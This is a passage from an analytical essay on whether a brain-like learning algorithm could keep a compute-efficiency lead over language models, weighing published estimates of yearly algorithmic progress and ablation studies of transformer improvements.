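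According to the essay, none of the three matches backpropagation on the work that frontier models do. Many such methods have to run the network forwards several times before each update, need helper networks, or get worse as the network grows. The essay gives no loss figures at equal compute, so we can't tell from it how far behind these methods are. But its assessment does suggest that copying the brain's learning rule is a poor way to get a lead with today's chips.

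Byrnes wouldn't claim that any existing method has a measured lead. *Foom & Doom 1* forecasts that the right method will look like a niche research topic until shortly before it becomes extremely powerful. We should expect today's poor results if that forecast is true, but also if no such method exists, so they give us little reason to believe in one.

### Whether it would be cheap on a chip

A learning method can suit the brain well and still have no advantage on a GPU. The brain's methods have to work with slow, noisy, imprecise tissue in which each neuron has access only to what is near it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a rule built for biology is unlikely to do better on a GPU, which has none of these limits.

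Although some parts of the brain's design take a lot of computation on a chip, others become unnecessary. Byrnes regards the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, as a massive workaround for slow nerve signals. An AI on a fast chip could leave it out.

Sparse activity may be one of the parts that take a lot of computation. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming GPU reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second only in dense matrix multiplication, where it multiplies every number in one large table by numbers in another. The brain is sparse, with very few of its synapses active at any moment. A chip that couldn't skip the idle synapses would have to process all 10¹⁴ of them at every step. At about 100 steps a second, which is Cannell's estimate of the brain's rhythm, that would take 10¹⁶ operations a second, compared with 10¹³ for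 the signals alone. Twenty years at that rate would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the lead over GPT-4 would be a factor of about 3.

Byrnes's calculator analogy is the natural answer, since someone who understood the method could write a dense version that does the same job without imitating individual synapses. That may be right, but people chose transformers partly because they run well on GPUs, and the brain's method wasn't selected for that. Byrnes also expects researchers to get most of the easy efficiency gains early, while they're still working with toy models. But no one can tell whether the brain's method has a good dense version without knowing the method, and the answer could easily matter by a factor of 100 in either direction.

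### Whether cost is the right comparison

Byrnes's thousandfold comparison is between systems that do different jobs. Byrnes's example of what AGI could do is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, all without human help. GPT-4 couldn't do that however much its users helped. Agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but those tasks are much smaller than founding and running a company. Byrnes expects that such agents will never be able to do that on their own.

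If "never" is right, no amount of compute would let a language model do these things, and the challenger's lead on them is infinite. An infinite lead divided by three each year is still infinite, so the argument that the lead shrinks would fail at its fourth premise.

But if language models could do these things with a million times more effective compute than they have now, anyone testing them today would still see them fail. In the formula, this would be an ordinary lead of at most a million, and a threefold gain each year would use it up in about 12.6 years, or sooner if budgets grew as well. Byrnes therefore has to claim that the limit is permanent, because it isn't enough for language models to be very far from doing these things.

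Byrnes doubts language models because of their reliance on imitation. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that they get most of their abilities from predicting human text, and much less from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In an invented example, pretraining raises the chance of solving some task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. The second step makes the model useful but takes only about 10 doublings of the chance, while the first takes 322. Byrnes concludes that language models should do well where people have left examples to learn from or where software can check the answers, and best where both are true. Byrnes leaves open whether checkable answers alone could take a model arbitrarily far beyond anything humans have thought about.

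Readers of the essay objected that a general way of reasoning might take up very little space in a model yet matter more than millions of facts. Companies also spend perhaps 20% of their training compute on reinforcement learning, and one reader pointed out that they would stop if more pretraining were better value for money. Byrnes agreed that a small change to a model can make it much better at what companies care about, and reworded a heading that had suggested otherwise. I find the readers' point persuasive as far as it goes. Knowing where an ability came from doesn't tell us how far it can improve.

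Language models have gone further beyond what people had managed in mathematics than in any other field. In the discussion under the essay, in mid-2026, Byrnes said that mathematicians who study the new results can quickly understand them using concepts they already have. Byrnes contrasted this with the two centuries in which people built modern number theory from almost nothing, and with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. Byrnes wrote that reinforcement learning on language models was doing nothing like that, "at least not today". Another commenter replied that Go is an unusually convenient subject for a machine to learn and a poor guide to messier ones.

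Byrnes mainly had in mind a result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points in a plane. For another result, on the Jacobian conjecture, Byrnes understood that the model's reasoning was still unreleased and that mathematicians were a bit puzzled about how it had found the answer. Such results don't refute Byrnes, because mathematics has a vast human literature to learn from, but they make it harder to identify the supposed limit. If a model can settle questions that human experts had left open, its limit can't be an inability to discover new things.

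Driving might be a cleaner test. Byrnes points out that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. That model would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. If that is right, the obstacle is at least partly the cost of computing, which falls over time.

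Byrnes still holds that there is a kind of "figuring things out" that language models can't do, "not now and not ever", but finds it tricky to turn this into predictions. Byrnes's firmest prediction is that language models won't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. Byrnes also leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity even if they didn't have to survive afterwards, but is less confident about this. Nearly all the work that anyone would pay an AI to do lies between today's abilities and those feats. Even if the firmest prediction is right, language models could still compete with a brain-like system for most of that work, and cost would matter again there.

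Some people who expect language models to reach AGI first don't think scale alone will be enough. One commenter on the sample-efficiency essay expects AGI somewhere between ten trillion and a quadrillion parameters, but a hobbled kind that is slow to learn deep skills. The essay's author thinks the missing pieces are mostly familiar ones, such as planning with a world model and learning after deployment, which still need to be combined and scaled up. Some of this work has begun. In a comment on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a reader pointed to work from February 2026 by the company Sakana on turning a document into an instant update to a language model. The two sides disagree about whether many such updates could add up to years of human learning.

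Language models may not need to learn as efficiently as people to compete with them, because a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as the chips allow, whereas each person has to be educated separately. The sample-efficiency essay argues that models could always need a hundred times more data than humans and still automate a great many jobs. The same reasoning applies to competition with a brain-like system. With millions of copies running, training becomes a small part of the cost of each answer, and by Byrnes's own rough figures for GPT-3, the brain was no cheaper to run.

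## What the measured rates of improvement measure

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on g, the factor by which language models cut their compute requirement each year. Published figures for g vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60. The thousandfold lead in the worked case falls to twelvefold after four years if g is 3, and disappears after 20 months if g is 60.

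Some of that disagreement is ordinary uncertainty, and some arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things. Their figures may measure how much less compute it takes to train a model, how much less it costs to run one, or how quickly cheap models match what expensive models have already done.

### Training compute for a given loss

Most people start from the figure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Epoch AI's article on 231 models. The researchers collected test results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of them, they had all the data they needed: the loss on a standard text, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank.

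The obvious way to measure progress would be to train a 2012 design with 2023 quantities of compute and see how badly it does, but hardly anyone has done that. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a scaling law with time in it. In simplified notation,

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the number of years since a reference date, and the fit supplies the other values. Without the two exponential factors, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which one term is the error from having too small a model and the other is the error from having too little text. The exponential factors shrink both errors as the years pass. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for a 2023 model than for a 2015 model of the same size with the same amount of data.

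To turn this into compute, ask how much larger the 2015 model would have to be to do as well as the 2023 one. Multiplying the size term by e^(−pt) has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(pt/α), and the result is the "effective" model size. Effective data works the same way, with q and β. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, effective compute is the actual compute times both multipliers, and the yearly gain is

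g = e^(p/α + q/β)

The exponents α and β are small, so a slight fall in loss is equivalent to a large gain in compute. If p were 0.05 and α were 0.1, for example, the size error would fall by 5% in a year, but the model would perform like one 65% larger. If the true α were 0.08, it would perform like one 87% larger. A small error in estimating how much size helps can therefore change g a lot.

In their preprint, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which they round to 5 to 14. Their NeurIPS conference paper still gives a halving time of about 8 months, but with an interval of 2 to 22 months. The wider interval roughly matches what they get by pooling many versions of the formula, whereas the preprint's interval comes from the one version they preferred. In the conference paper,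 the preferred version gives 6.1 months. They also say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest rates in the interval.

A halving time of 8 months is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Over four years, six halvings would shrink a thousandfold lead to about 16-fold. Across the preprint's interval, the remaining lead would be between 1.3-fold and 93-fold, and the conference paper's interval is wider. With a halving time of 22 months, the challenger would keep a 220-fold lead, while with a halving time of 2 months it would lose its whole lead in 20 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. This range is close to the preprint's interval and makes the rate look more certain than it is.

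The time terms also include the effects of everything that model size and data quantity don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. The remainder includes gains from both better training text and better algorithms, which Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate. Developers also scaled up their models while improving their methods, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Extrapolating the rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues saw no gain even half that large in their data. Gundlach and colleagues trace much of the extrapolated gain to changes that help more at larger scale.

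The formula also treats all labs as equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. At that extreme, compute requirements would take six years to halve, g would be about 1.1, and a thousandfold lead would still be about 630-fold after four years. Anson Ho, one of the paper's first authors, conceded in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the objection is potentially devastating.

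### A guess from inside a company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a somewhat higher figure in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he put it at "maybe ~4x/year", which he called a guess, and gave no data or interval. He wrote that the gains come from improvements that every leading company regularly finds, which multiply its effective compute often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and once in a while by 10.

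Some of these improvements change the model, and others run it more efficiently on its chips. Amodei adds that new generations of chips have the same effect, and contrasts his guess of fourfold a year with a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold that excluded hardware. His guess may therefore include some hardware progress, which would help a challenger too. If cheaper chips contribute a factor of 1.3 a year, other improvements contribute about 3.1, and after four years the thousandfold lead falls to 11-fold rather than fourfold.

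Compounding makes the guess look less plausible. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes calculates that a factor of 4 a year becomes about 16,000 over seven years, which he finds impossible to believe. He estimates that better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

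But Amodei's essay applies the fourfold annual rate to the cost decreases of 2023 and 2024, not to all seven years, and says that progress had probably sped up a good deal since 2020. If the growth rate had climbed steadily from 1.68-fold to 4-fold a year, the total improvement over seven years would be about 800-fold. Byrnes considered a similar reading and rejected it because he thought Amodei must have had at least 3,000-fold in mind. That seems too confident given how loosely Amodei worded the guess. Still, even 800-fold is far more than Byrnes's tenfold, and some of the gap must come from the better data and chip-specific engineering that Byrnes counts separately.

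Software that keeps more of a chip busy makes a training run cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations in it. The challenger's lead measured in FLOP therefore stays the same, but its lead in cost shrinks if the software works only for transformers.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of whether a model can write software, and the benchmarks that do test such skills tend to become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and the gap between the two predicts the score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

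They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + m

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and m is the quality of its algorithms and data. If m rises by Δm in a year, developers need e^(Δm/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, m rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

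That number depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. The original Llama models give a rate of 5 and the Llama 2 models give 4, but the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the general improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 result less, but had no strong reason to reject it. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from no gain to a factor of 50.

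If language models improve sixfold a year, a thousandfold lead lasts a little under four years, so the challenger in the worked case would come to market just as they caught up. If they improve fourfold a year, it would arrive with about a fourfold lead. Ho and colleagues also tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones and estimated a ninefold improvement a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They tried to leave out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. They also assumed that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

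Epoch AI's newest figure is a personal best guess that Anson Ho made in February 2026. He put the rate at a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The guess is meant to cover all training, including reinforcement learning, which earlier estimates mostly miss because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Ho says his guess might change from day to day.

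One direct comparison suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the scores of other GPT models to estimate the efficiency gain gives a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Ho also sees the same difficulty that Byrnes saw in Amodei's guess. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but the two models' algorithms don't look very different. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of this, but isn't sure they account for the full factor of a million.

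Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page has no yearly rate for software efficiency.

### The cost of running a model

Amodei points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, which works out to a sixfold fall in price per year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the fall in prices more systematically. They recovered price lists for April 2024 to October 2025 from the Internet Archive, took the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied its price per token by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark. This matters because a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer.

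Next they estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the decline was only about half as large. Their best data were for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they had 138 prices for 93 models. For a software engineering benchmark they had only 21 prices, and the estimate was so uncertain that there might have been no progress.

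A price can fall because a seller accepts a smaller profit. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep prices near cost. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining price decline was a factor of about 3 a year. On GPQA Diamond the factor is 3.22, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

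*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier analysis by much the same team (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues), shows that the measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the method. Grouping open models by score and following the cheapest in each group gave a factor of about 12 a year, while fitting one trend to all the models gave 3 to 4. In *The Price of Progress*, with closed models included, the price of reaching the lowest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, and the price of reaching the highest range fell by a factor of 31.

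Byrnes warns against treating the 3 here as confirmation of the 2.8 from Ho and colleagues, because training and running are different costs and a developer can trade one for the other. Training a small model on far more text than usual takes more compute to reach the same performance, but the finished model is cheaper to run because it uses fewer parameters per token. Running costs can therefore fall partly because developers train less efficiently. Byrnes thinks most of the decline in running costs comes from distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of the largest ones and so improve as those do.

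This rate matters for a challenger whose selling point is that it runs cheaply, though a brain-like system may not be cheaper to run than a language model. A system that cost a tenth as much to run would lose that advantage in about two years at a rate of 3.22 times a year, or in 1.2 to 5.3 years across the confidence interval.

### Catching up with a level already reached

The largest well-known figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an analysis by Aaron Scher that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published in December 2025. It uses training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

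In Scher's data, GPT-4 was the first model to score 20 on that index, in March 2023. Scher added a point to a graph whenever a later model reached 20 with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. The graph had eight points by July 2025, and the best-fitting line through them showed training compute falling by a factor of 8.6 a year.

Scher repeated this at five-point intervals along the index. The slopes ranged from 2.1 a year at a score of 50 to nearly 30,000 a year at a score of 45. Scher combined them using weights chosen by judgement, giving more weight to levels with more data, and got 57, which was rounded to 60 in the title. The median slope is only 16. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200.

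As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Qwen3 model released seven and a half months after a Qwen2.5 model did better on the benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. That is about a 40-fold reduction in compute per year, so fast catch-up happens in at least some cases.

A reader objected that results this scattered show the method is unreliable. The reader first blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used so much compute for the results they got that any line starting from either model would fall steeply. Scher left both out and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16. The reader withdrew that claim but kept the broader objection. Epoch AI gives an even stranger case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a factor of 5¹², or 244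 million, but nobody thinks algorithms improved that much, and the gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed to.

The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains. Developers can tune newer models for well-known tests, and questions from older tests leak into training data. The index also includes tasks that require using software tools, and almost nobody trained models for these in early 2023. Many of the later models can also reason at length before answering. This raises their scores for little extra training compute but uses more compute per answer, so some of the measured saving is compute that has moved from training to use.

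The data also leave out many proprietary models, because their developers don't publish enough to estimate the compute. Scher agreed that this could make some lines too steep. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case Grok 3 would not have been the starting point. The reader suspected that the omissions usually make progress look slower than it was.

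Despite this, Scher and the reader made similar forecasts. Scher predicted that matching one DeepSeek model a year later would take 20 times less compute, and the reader predicted about 13 times less. The reader also agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low an estimate for catch-up.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Their results show how much the rate of improvement depends on what is measured. They separated progress shared across developers from the advantages of particular companies and models. Between the first part of the period and the last, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 per year measured between the midpoints of the two parts. But the least compute that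 any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50, and with small developers included it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Since the data span two and a half years, these declines correspond to factors of at least 5 and 36 per year.

The low and high figures come from the same set of models. The low figure is a typical developer's rate of improvement, a factor of 3.5 a year. The high figure comes from a line through the record holders, the models that happened to be most efficient when they were released. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company's models could differ in efficiency by a factor of 41, even after allowing for release dates. Because models vary this much, the efficiency record will tend to improve as companies release more small models, even if their typical methods stay the same.

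### Which rate to use

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3 in the preprint, 1.5 to 64 in the conference paper) | Ho and colleagues (2024) |
| Effective-compute gains at leading companies, perhaps including hardware | About 4, no range given | Amodei |
| Training compute for a given test score, progress shared by all developers | About 3.5 | Mertens and colleagues |
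| Training compute for a given capability, most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| The same, with reinforcement learning included | 10 (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Price of running a model at a given score | 5 to 10 | *The Price of Progress* |
| The same, without hardware and competition | About 3 (1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond) | *The Price of Progress* |
| Least training compute for a score already reached | 16 or 57, depending on the average | *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* |

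If a challenger is meant to overtake the best language models, g should be the factor by which frontier developers each year reduce the training compute they need for a given result. The estimates of 2.8, 6 and 10 are all attempts to measure this. If the challenger doesn't improve while it matures, a thousandfold lead lasts 6.6 years at 2.8, 3.9 years at 6 and 3 years at 10. The estimate of 2.8 is based on the most data, but the data end in 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, which companies now rely on heavily. For a challenger that starts today, a range of 3 to 10 is probably the best estimate of g that anyone can give.

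Forecasters often choose a low estimate to be cautious. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, cites an estimate of 6 but uses 3 in its projection of effective compute, which it describes as conservative. A low estimate is cautious when predicting fast progress in AI, but it favours the challenger in the argument about a shrinking lead.

Byrnes's figure of 30% a year covers only improvements to the core learning algorithm. At that rate, a thousandfold lead would last 26 years, which would favour the challenger far more. But g also has to include language-model developers' gains from better data, because a brain-like system that didn't learn from text would gain nothing from that data.

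Catch-up rates mostly don't belong in this calculation, because they depend on someone having already trained a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. But BERT had to be trained first, and training both took 103% as much compute as training BERT alone. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but it doesn't by itself produce a better model than the best one available.

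The case is different if the challenger is meant to make today's abilities cheap, for example by letting a small company train something as good as a current language model on a few chips. The company could distil a language model instead, so the challenger has to beat distillation, and a rate of 16 or more may be the right one. A challenger that could learn from a language model's outputs would get some of the same benefit, which would raise h along with g, but Byrnes's brain-like system probably couldn't learn that way.

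## Where the measured gains came from

If the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, the savings from identifiable inventions should multiply to the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account in this way for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. They removed inventions from a modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute the older version needed to perform equally well.

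### Taking a transformer apart

The test model had 3.6 million parameters, while even the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 had 124 million. Gundlach and colleagues trained each version on web text and counted the operations needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions reached.

| Newer method | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing numbers before each layer's main step (pre-RMSNorm) | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87 |
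| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer norm | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes halved the compute requirement, and together they saved less than their separate gains would suggest. When the researchers undid four of them at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate effects. They attribute the difference to parts of a design suiting each other. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. The 1.33 figure is itself uncertain, since comparing individual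 training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.

The full step from an LSTM, an older kind of network, to the modern transformer accounted for a factor of 7.9. For improvements that are hard to test on a tiny model, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 to explain.

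### Gains that grow with compute

They found most of the missing factor by training models of different sizes. Their transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They assumed no model could get its loss below 1.9 on this text, and fitted a curve to the part of the loss above that floor. This part fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. For a transformer with the four changes undone, it fell as C^(−0.089), so those changes hardly affected the exponent.

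The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its curve is steeper. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute typically used by notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, a scaling-law study led them to put most of any extra compute into larger models and comparatively little into more text. In 2022, the study behind the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the old advice required only 1.2 times as much compute as the new advice at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴. The small difference at low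 compute helps explain why it took two years to notice the mistake. The formula assumes that developers followed the old advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

Extending everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, where the trend in training compute stood in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
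| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| The smaller changes and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The total equals a 2.1-fold gain a year and is a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their own slopes could explain the gap.

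The total gain differs a good deal between versions of the paper. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, about twice the latest figure. The share attributed to the two switches has changed less. In the latest version it is 88% for 2023. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the original version, put it at 91% when extended to the compute of 2025.

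The total is so sensitive to its inputs that the exact figure deserves little trust. Changing the gap between the two slopes by up to 25% either way would put the gain anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, objects that the original version used LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ operations to draw conclusions about 10²³. The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, because hardly anyone has studied how to scale them. In one test, turning off one standard setting improved an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better tuning might therefore shrink the transformer's advantage. The two switches still accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that conclusion seems safer than any particular total.

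### One change that looks like years of progress

An efficiency gain that grows with scale can look like a series of new inventions. Suppose a lab switches from LSTMs to transformers, then changes nothing for six years except its training compute, which it increases tenfold every two years. Suppose also that the transformer starts out ten times as efficient as an LSTM, and that this advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

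| Year | Operations used | Operations an LSTM would need | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 20 |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²¹ | 40 |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 8 × 10²² | 80 |

Compared with an LSTM, the lab's models became eight times as efficient over six years, a gain of 41% a year, although the lab hasn't changed its algorithm since year 0. The same models show no progress when compared with the year-0 transformer design. Both calculations are correct and differ only in their baseline. Gundlach and colleagues found an even larger contrast using their fitted curves. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with more compute each year, gained 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary transformers, which remained half as efficient throughout.

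It isn't settled how much this affects the estimate by Ho and colleagues. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that their data include many transformers trained at different dates with different amounts of compute, so their method could in principle separate the effect of newer algorithms from that of more compute. But the same reader admitted that compute and training date were so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho now thinks that much of the measured gain may have come from scaling up a few inventions.

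One way to avoid the problem is to hold compute fixed. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. Much of that gain came from the transformer. From 2019 to 2023, after the switch to transformers, the same experiments imply a gain of only 2.85-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The essay also analyses a competition to train a small GPT-2-like model quickly and finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, so the experiments may have missed some inventions.

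### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes used the original version of these results and readers' comments for an account that runs to early 2026. He puts improvements to the core learning algorithm first, with the transformer by far the largest and the Chinchilla correction next. He assigns a factor of ten to everything else since 2018. To get it, he multiplies up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for tricks they didn't cover, then rounds the result.

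Another kind of improvement lets models work with long texts. The original transformer's memory needs grew so much with text length that the chips would have sat almost idle on all but fairly short texts. A method from 2019 cut the memory but made the model worse, and later methods recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes considers this work very important but has no number for it, and tests on short texts wouldn't measure its benefit.

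Byrnes separately counts the gains from fitting software to particular chips. He guesses that a hasty first version of a training program might leave room for a 20-fold efficiency gain, and that a threefold gain might remain even after months of work. But a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Each new generation of chips also requires redoing much of the work. He therefore doesn't think these gains can keep compounding.

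Better data is the fourth kind. Companies pay experts to write examples, use strong models to produce text for weaker ones, and filter out poor material. Byrnes is almost certain that this improves the best models, since companies wouldn't otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it, but he doesn't know how much it helps.

Byrnes's last group contains changes that he doesn't think efficiency can measure, such as training models to follow human preferences, reason at length, handle images or use software tools. One reader objected that a small model that has learned to reason can match a larger one that hasn't, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. The objection seems right for any comparison based on finished work. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models also use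 much more compute per answer. Multiplying Byrnes's factor of ten by that tenfold gain raises the yearly improvement since 2018 from a factor of about 1.3 to about 1.8.

Byrnes originally put the first category at 3 to 5, and raised it after readers objected. The most detailed objection was *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment listing 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. The commenter estimated that one of these, an optimizer called Muon, gives a factor of about 2 by itself. A member of the MIT team replied that the team knew about such methods, but ended its analysis in mid-2023 because the estimate it was trying to explain ended then.

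The same commenter argued that Byrnes had overstated the importance of chip-specific work. Published training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, and those listed since 2022 used between 38% and 55%, less than a twofold improvement. Byrnes accepted this and rewrote that part too. The commenter's other example was Gopher, a 2021 model family from DeepMind that matched two 2023 model families on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter suspected that DeepMind had better methods than it had published. Byrnes didn't accept this example, because Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the result.

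### Matching GPT-2 for $73

As a check on his account, Byrnes used the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 for nanochat. He splits it as

600 ≈ 6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (chip-specific work) × 8 (data)

The whole fall over seven years averages a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. Learning algorithms account for a factor of 5, or only 1.26 a year. Including data brings the combined factor to 40, or 1.7 a year, and including chip-specific work as well brings it to 100, or 1.9 a year.

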